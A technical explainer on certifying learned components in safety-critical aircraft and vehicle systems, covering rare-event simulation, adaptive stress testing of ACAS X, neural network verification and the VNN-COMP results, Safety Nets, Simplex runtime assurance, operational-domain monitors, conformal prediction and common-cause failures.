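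- Subset simulation, which *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) builds on, splits a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. A one-in-a-million failure might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance.
- A surrogate, a cheap statistical model of the simulator, can predict which scenarios are worth running. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses one for expensive simulators. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used one on a neural runway detector in work with Xwing.

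### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A learning algorithm controlled the random part of the simulation, in this case how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Its reward had three parts:

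- At each step, it received the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it had chosen.
- If the run ended in a near collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, it received a bonus.
- If not, it received a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so that it could learn from near misses.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so once the algorithm has found a near collision, it can improve its reward only by finding a more likely one.

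Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations for each, and found near collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so one began its climb from below the other. Some failures occurred only when a pilot first did the opposite of the instruction, which pilots don't normally do. The team reported its findings to the developers while they were still working on ACAS X. Because the search looked for failures, the 18 percent doesn't measure collision risk. A later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.017 percent of nearly 6 million encounters simulated without a search.

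In the other 82 encounters, either no near collision was possible or the search failed to find one, and Lee and colleagues could not tell which. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how much confidence a search that finds no failures should give. A proof covering every input in a region would settle whether a failure is possible there.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and Lee and colleagues tested it without seeing its internal state. They needed only to set the simulator's random seeds and observe the outcome of each run. An independent certifier could test a product the same way if its developer refused to share the source code but supplied a working copy.

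Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for scenarios in which only one of them fails. This could supplement regression tests after a software update. For road vehicles, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds likelier failures than the tree search Lee and colleagues used, and does so more efficiently. But Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that such searches tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and leave much of the search space unexplored.

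### Scenario catalogues and coverage

In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the ODD into scenarios, as the National Academies propose, and vary the details of each. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams work out the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid, though it could also mean that the teams overlooked the same things.

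Nobody can run every variation. Ten details with five possible values each already make nearly 10 million combinations. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of how well a set of tests covers the possibilities. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region that contains no tests. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of tests in a region and that region's share of the whole space. Testers can also measure coverage of the simulated world's states, but if many of them are unreachable, coverage never gets close to 100 percent. One solution is to stop when further tests barely increase coverage.

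Dispersion and star discrepancy depend on the size of a region, not on how often its conditions occur or how dangerous they are. They also depend on which details the engineers chose to vary. If the engineers leave wet surfaces out of a catalogue of runway approaches, its coverage can be perfect even though it includes no glare off a wet runway.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to combine a learned search with an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The team built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving and trained it to challenge the car under test. The surrounding cars drive naturally, except that at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability learned by a neural network. Importance sampling then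 corrects the crash rate for the altered probabilities. Changing so few moments helps keep the importance weights from becoming extreme.

Training such a network is difficult because at most moments nothing the other cars do could cause a crash, and these moments add only noise. Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data, which makes the method "dense". In the basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8 percent of the time steps. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in natural traffic.

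The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
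| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The evidence for the basic test is strong, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations in natural traffic, and the crash rates, crash types and impact speeds matched those from the test. The speed-up doesn't count the computation needed for training, which used 500 processor cores, but the trained traffic also worked on a second driving system without retraining.

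The track tests covered the car's planning and control but not its ability to see other cars. The car was a real Lincoln MKZ, but the traffic was virtual, and the car received the positions of the other vehicles by radio. Feng and colleagues also used a simpler traffic model for these tests to keep the number of laps manageable. They note that their scenarios mainly vary moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios, and leave out others such as weather. By "unbiased" they mean that the estimate agrees on average with their simulation of natural traffic, so whether it agrees with real roads depends on how realistic that simulation is.

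They also found that a more obvious training method, in which the network generates its own training data, gave crash rates that were too low. If the network stops trying a manoeuvre that causes crashes, those crashes no longer appear in the data, and the estimate leaves them out. They avoided this by generating the data with a fixed rule that tried a dangerous manoeuvre 1 percent of the time.

### When the simulator is wrong

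Errors in a simulator carry over into the estimated failure rate. Suppose the simulator assumes that glare affects one approach in 10,000, when it actually affects one in 2,000. Suppose also that the simulated sun is too soft, so the detector misses 1 percent of runways in simulated glare but 3 percent in real glare. The true failure rate is then 15 times the estimate. Running more simulations narrows the error bar without correcting the estimate. If only the frequency of glare is wrong, the tester can recalculate the weights and keep the old runs, but correcting the sun requires new simulations.

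Weighting simulated scenarios can't correct for ones that the simulator never produces. The National Academies point out that systems in open environments will meet new kinds of vehicles and objects even within their operational design domain (ODD), and a catalogue can't include things that don't exist yet.

A simulator can also produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these false alarms and distinguishes them from false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses failures that would happen in reality. The paper cites experiments in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and others in which only some of the failures found in simulation also occurred on a physical vehicle.

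Engineers usually validate a simulator for a stated purpose by comparing it with real measurements. They can check simulated camera images against photographs, braking distances against track tests, and the behaviour of simulated drivers against recorded traffic. They can then run the same scenarios in simulation and on a track to see whether the system fails the same ones in both. They can't directly check a simulated failure rate of one in a million, because that would take the testing that simulation is meant to replace, but they can check the parts of the calculation. Weather records would show how often glare occurs, and about 1,100 real approaches in glare would be enough to measure a 1 percent miss rate to within 30 percent.

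Researchers seldom check whether simulation matches real driving at every stage, from sensor images to crashes. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, and 94 percent reported some form of measurement or validation. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those studies don't establish which discrepancies change a test's result. More realistic images are therefore weak evidence that a simulator estimates the failure rate more accurately. This matters for approval because some road-vehicle rules accept evidence from simulation.

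Developers can also overfit to the tests. If they fix each failure and rerun the same scenarios, the pass rate will rise even if the system has improved only on those scenarios. Drawing new scenarios, or having a separate team write them, helps unless the developers have tuned the system to quirks of the simulator, because the new scenarios share those quirks. An importance sampling distribution fitted to an old version's failures can also fit the new version poorly, so that new kinds of failure turn up rarely and with very large weights.

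### Simulators that are learned models

Some simulators are now learned models themselves. These world models learn from recordings to predict what a camera will show next, given what the vehicle or robot does. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes two systems, WorldEval and WorldGym, that replace a hand-built simulator with a learned video model. WorldGym starts from real images and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot succeeded. According to the survey, one learned model can now be used both to train a system and to test it. That makes overfitting to the simulator a serious risk, because a system that learns to exploit the model's mistakes during training will be tested against the same mistakes.

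Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that the usual methods of validating simulators do not carry over to world models. Engineers can check a conventional simulator's components against physics or recorded data, but a world model generates futures for which no recording exists. It also learns mostly from ordinary driving, so if the car under test swerves in a way that human drivers rarely do, the model has little basis for predicting what happens next. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) similarly reports that such models often perform much worse in conditions unlike their training data. A search for rare crashes will therefore tend to reach the situations where the model is least reliable, and may mostly find the model's errors rather than the car's failures.

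Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it.

| Level | What the simulator's developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and remains coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within declared conditions and a declared time span, and the simulator refuses cases outside them |
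| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the system under test |
| L4 | Within the declared conditions, results in simulation predict results in reality |

Two driving models, Vista and Epona, were measured on L0, L1 and the time span in L2. The model with better video quality was worse at following the car's actions, so a developer who chose a simulator by video quality would have picked the wrong one. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that good video doesn't guarantee correct reactions.

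Oefinger and colleagues would accept a simulator's results as safety evidence only at L4, and they note that general methods for L2 do not exist yet. L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. That requirement may still be too weak for certification, because a simulator could rank ten driving systems in the right order and still underestimate every crash rate by a factor of ten. For now, learned simulators seem better suited to suggesting failures that engineers can try to reproduce on a test track than to estimating how often those failures will happen.

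## Proving properties of neural networks

For some neural networks, a mathematical proof can settle whether any failures remain after a search in simulation has found none. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in X leads to an output in Y. For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y might contain every output except "clear of conflict". The verifier may instead find a counterexample, an input in X that gives an output outside Y, or run out of time.

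### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a very small network, with two inputs a and b that each lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b)

Suppose the network is safe only if y never exceeds 0. The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity in turn. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. These intervals show that y is at most 1, which is true but doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the highest value of the first term with the lowest value of the second, and no input produces both.

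Linear bound propagation gets a tighter result by recording how each quantity depends on the inputs. Since a + b is never negative, its ReLU is a + b. The ReLU of a − b never rises above the line (a − b + 1)/2. Substituting both gives y ≤ 1/2 − a/2 − 3b/2, so y is at most 1/2.

Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If a is at least as large as b, the first ReLU equals a − b, so y = (a − b) − (a + b) = −2b, which is at most 0. If a is smaller than b, the first ReLU is 0 and y = −(a + b), which is also at most 0. Branch and bound automates this procedure. It calculates a bound, and wherever the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. It can split a ReLU into its two cases, as here, or divide the range of an input. Dividing input ranges alone would never complete this proof, because the bound stays slightly above 0 even in the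 smallest square around a = b = 0.

Solver-based methods check whether any numbers satisfy the network's equations and make y greater than 0. If the solver shows that none do, it has proved the property. Standard algorithms handle the weighted sums easily, but each ReLU has two cases, and the solver may have to rule out every combination of them. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this makes the search grow exponentially.

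A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they fail to prove y ≤ 0 even though it is true. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can split every ReLU. Soundness matters more for certification because an unsound verifier can approve a bad network, which is worse than failing to approve a good one, as an incomplete verifier sometimes does.

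### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a solver could handle a network designed for a real safety task. The method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. It first satisfies the weighted sums while allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input, and then tries to correct the mismatches. In the small example, it might start with a = b = 0 and a first ReLU that wrongly outputs 1, which makes y = 1. Correcting that output brings y to 0, so this attempt yields no counterexample.

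The solver splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that splitting is often unnecessary. This saves a lot of work, because 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *DeepSafe* (2017) points out that the method is still sound and complete.

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Five inputs describe the encounter, and five outputs score the possible pieces of advice, such as turning left. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks.

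*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) uses the same networks and properties as a benchmark. The benchmark consists of 186 checks, covering four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. These checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property holds in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks fail a quarter of the checks. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that engineers can examine.

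SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, completed only 92 of the 186. Splitting therefore accounts for about half of the results.

### What current verifiers can handle

The competition has run every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 checks, with average time limits ranging from 20 seconds to 20 minutes depending on the benchmark. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It settled 94 percent of the checks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92 percent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months by having the AI model Claude write the code.

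The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | What each property covers | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter controller | 275 | Stability throughout a region of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of all five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Sensor errors, direction of change, expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
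| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The strong properties are for small networks, while those for large networks cover only inputs close to a single image. The success rates can't be compared between rows because the teams that proposed some of the benchmarks, including the α,β-CROWN team, had removed easy cases.

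Size alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. The verifier doesn't have to split a ReLU that is always on or always off for the inputs in X, so a huge network can be manageable when the permitted input changes are small enough. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to leave more ReLUs undecided without changing the function they compute, which makes them harder to verify. Transformers are difficult to verify even at modest size because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU.

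Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One classified 57 percent of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 35 percent that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 2 steps, the corresponding figures for a similar network were 84 and 66 percent. Of 60,000 checks on six such networks, 5 percent were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

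Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT made 94. A newcomer called Agate made 955, largely because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is harder to detect. The organisers can catch one only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

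On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would have scored as well as ACT on it. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A certifier would have good reason to ask for the same, because it would then need to trust only the checker.

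### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for classifiers of any size, without looking inside them. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives one answer with probability p, and p is above one half, that answer remains the most common one for every input within a distance of

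R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Changing the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the classifier gives the top answer on one side of a flat boundary and a different answer on the other, and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. A proportion p of the copies starts on the top-answer side, so the centre of the cloud starts σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. The majority answer changes only when the centre crosses the boundary.

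The developer has to estimate p from samples, using the same arithmetic as in failure-free testing. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, R is then 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, R rises only to 0.95.

With 1,000 copies, reducing the chance of a wrong guarantee from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the distance R only from 0.62 to 0.51. That chance applies to the guarantee for a single image, so it has no direct relation to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The distance is also small for large images. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 pixel values, and a total change of 0.62 spread evenly over them changes each value by less than half a step on a 255-step brightness scale.

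The guarantee applies to the majority answer over noisy copies, so the deployed system has to run the classifier many times for each image. This could be too slow for a car or aircraft. The classifier also has to work well on noisy images, which can reduce its accuracy on clean ones.

### Safety Nets

Verification can cover a system's whole task if engineers already have a complete specification. The designers of ACAS X have one, a decision table that gives the best advice for each point on a grid of possible encounters. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version for horizontal manoeuvres needs more than 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space, but the networks get some entries wrong.

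A Safety Net corrects every one of those errors. Engineers train a network on the whole original table, run it on every entry and put the correct advice for each entry it gets wrong into a small lookup table. In flight, the system checks whether the encounter is in the lookup table and uses the network only if it isn't. The network and lookup table together match the original table at every entry, however poor the network is, because a worse network just requires a larger lookup table. Engineers can test the network on its training data without the usual risk of overestimating its performance, since those data include every entry it will have to handle.

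Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built two of these systems at the German Aerospace Center (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). They used HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the decision table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
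| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a current flight computer. On a workstation, they produced an output in under a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs only about one output per second.

The comparison with 4 GiB makes the savings look larger than they are, because the simplified tables are much smaller than the real one. At one byte per entry, a plain list of the best advice would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. They warn that their sizes don't predict the size of a production system, where a single network might have to cover 1.2 billion entries. Compression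 would be more valuable at that scale, but they haven't tested their method on a table that large.

The guarantee covers only the points on the grid. Real encounters usually fall between them, and the system treats each one as the nearest grid point. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the actual direction can differ by up to 4.5 degrees from the one the system uses. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is almost 800 feet sideways. The advice for the nearest grid point may still be right for the actual encounter, but the check doesn't prove it.

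In 2021 Damour, de Grancey and colleagues checked continuous regions instead of grid points. They took a restricted set of encounters, with fixed speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach, and divided it into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table everywhere inside it, first with a fast bounding method and then with solvers including Reluplex. If the proof failed, they stored the table's advice for the whole box. This gives a stronger guarantee, but each box requires a proof, whereas a grid point requires only a single run of the network.

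Both versions assume the decision table is correct. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X and found near collisions caused by the system's own advice. A Safety Net would reproduce that kind of mistake.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Nobody can write a decision table for a pedestrian detector or define in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. Such a proof rules out attacks like the invisible pattern that made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich, at least for the images they check.

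Proving local robustness falls far short of proving safety. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust, yet it misses every pedestrian. The proofs also cover only small changes to the chosen images, and real conditions vary far more. In the competition's benchmark for camera movement, the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The proofs guarantee nothing for inputs outside the proved region, so the system needs a monitor to recognise them.

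A second network that generates images can make the property more meaningful. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the network under test steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark's designers connected this network to an image generator whose inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers for other variation in the scene. A verifier can then prove a property for every position in a range. Nine tools settled all 60 checks in 2026. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so engineers have to validate the generator as they would a simulator.

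### From the proved model to the running code

A proof about a trained network may not hold for the version that runs on an aircraft, because the two can do their arithmetic differently. Suppose the aircraft's computer stores one weight of the small example network as 0.99 instead of 1, so that it computes y = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(0.99a + b). When a is 1 and b is 0, y is 0.01, and the property y ≤ 0 no longer holds.

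Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels at which developers can specify the calculation:

- Level 0 gives only the mathematical formulas.
- Level 1 adds the number format and what happens when a result doesn't fit. An 8-bit integer, for example, can't represent 127 + 1.
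- Level 2 fixes the order of every operation, since rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). It also fixes the approximations for functions such as the exponential.
- Level 3 specifies how the hardware carries out and rounds each operation, so that the two versions give identical results down to the last bit.

A proof carries over directly at level 3, provided the verifier's analysis used that exact arithmetic. Reaching this level is expensive, so Valot and colleagues propose an error budget for the lower levels. Suppose a runway detector is allowed to misplace a corner by at most 5 pixels, and the trained model's largest error on the test images is 4.2 pixels. The deployed version can then differ from the trained one by at most 0.8 pixels.

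A proof covers every input in X, so a budget that covers only the test images is not enough to transfer the proof to the deployed version. Developers would have to show that the difference stays within the budget throughout X, or run the verifier on the deployed version with its actual number format and rounding. The competition's organisers face a milder form of this problem when they judge counterexamples. They run every network in one fixed software environment and acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit could be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

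## Monitors, fallbacks and redundancy around the model

Verifiers can prove strong properties only for small networks, and testing can't rule out very rare failures in large ones. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by making the system's safety depend less on the learned model. They add a simpler component, certify it to a high level, and let it override the model.

The idea also works when the complex component is a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system only compared the path of a possible recovery with a map of the terrain,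 and had no information about the pilot's condition.

### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It consists of a complex controller, a simple backup, a monitor and a switching rule. With a learned model as the complex controller, each time step goes as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the state of the system and predicts the state that the command would lead to.
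3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the switching rule lets the command through.
4. If not, the backup takes control.

The rule for switching from a learned controller to a backup has to test whether the backup can still recover, which is stricter than testing whether the system is within its limits now. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it covers another 10 metres, and if the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the backup has to take over at 52 metres. At 30 metres the car hasn't hit anything yet, but the backup can no longer stop it in time.

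| Part | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | It can't block or corrupt the other parts; its commands may be wrong |
| Backup | From every state in which it may take over, it keeps the system within its limits and brings it to a condition it can maintain |
| Monitor | It measures the relevant state accurately and quickly enough, and it detects its own sensor failures |
| Switching rule | It hands over in time, whatever the learned controller commands |

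The proof also depends on a model of the physical world. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 79 metres, so a rule that switches at 52 metres fails.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. It can just stop the car or keep the aeroplane circling. In Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets, the override is just a lookup table. If the backup is too complex to verify, the system can check each of the backup's plans during operation and, when a new plan fails, follow the last one that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is safe even if the backup sometimes produces unsafe commands. Engineers then have to verify the checker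 instead of the backup.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) isolated the learned controller by running it on the same chip as the safety functions but in a separate virtual machine, so that a crash or cyberattack on one side would not spread to the other. For a balancing pendulum, they calculated the region from which the backup could recover. For a small rover, they found no equations that covered every dangerous situation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles, which is a weaker guarantee.

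Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that it never does in the traditional design, and presents a method for returning control and retraining the controller after a mistake. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable, so the conditions for returning control are usually stricter than those for keeping it.

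The main attraction for certifiers is that developers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety proof. If the safety case is based on failure-free miles, they may have to start it again after every update. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the pattern still requires some confidence in the main controller, and that it adds cost and more parts that can fail. They advise against using it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

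False alarms can make a monitor useless by leading people to switch it off. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In tests, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the system to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

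### Monitoring a model that interprets images

Simplex requires a trustworthy measurement of the dangerous state. An F-16 gets its position from its navigation system, but a car's learned detector may be its only way to locate a pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian, a monitor that relies on its output will miss the danger too. Engineers therefore also monitor the model itself and the conditions it operates in. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for a British defence laboratory include separate guards for a system's environment, health and behaviour.

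The simplest monitor uses information such as the time, position and weather to check whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ODD needs a range for each condition and rules for how the conditions interact, and that experts often can't write down the interactions in advance. A monitor that accepts low sun and a wet runway separately may also accept them together, even if the combination blinds the detector.

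They propose building the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The total score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

and x is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. The same records always produce the same boundary, so a certifier can reproduce it. But the monitor can't react to anything that nobody measured. If the records don't describe runway markings, a repainted runway gets the same score as before.

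Another kind of monitor compares the image itself, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. Such a monitor misses some kinds of novelty, and if it is a neural network, it also needs its own evidence. Christensen and colleagues left such networks out of their method because each would require separate training, assurance and even its own ODD.

Rare events also make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose one approach in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the ordinary ones. In a million approaches, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so 99 percent of its alarms will be false.

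### Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

A monitor can also trigger the fallback when the model is uncertain. The probabilities that a network attaches to its answers are often too high, but conformal prediction can turn them into a statement with a mathematical guarantee. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. Each gets a score s that is high when the model fits the true answer badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to that answer. Let q be the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate the developer will accept. For a new input x, the system outputs every answer that scores no higher than q:

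C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the saved examples, then

P(the true answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds because the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 999 examples and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score and the set contains the true answer at least 99 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets are larger. A car could slow down whenever the set includes "pedestrian".

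The 99 percent is an average over all cases, so it can hide poor results in a rare group. Suppose 2 percent of a car's images show people in dark clothing at night. The sets might contain the true answer for only 60 percent of these images and for 99.8 percent of the others, which averages 99 percent. If the share of these night images rises to 20 percent in winter, average coverage falls to 92 percent, even though the model has not changed.

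Developers can restore the guarantee for a group by calibrating on it separately, but they have to know which group matters and collect enough examples of it. An informative 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 examples from the group, and an error rate of one in a million requires 999,999. Conformal prediction is useful for deciding when to use a fallback, but it can't show that failures are extremely rare without a correspondingly large dataset.

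### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers have long used redundant channels to get high reliability from less reliable parts. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the system fails only when both do. If the failures are independent, this happens once in a million demands. Now suppose that 10 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability of a joint failure is then

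0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, collects several definitions of common-cause failures. The one in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, covers events that make two or more separate channels fail at the same time, causing the whole system to fail. For learned models, the shared cause may be a gap in the training data or an image that is hard to interpret.

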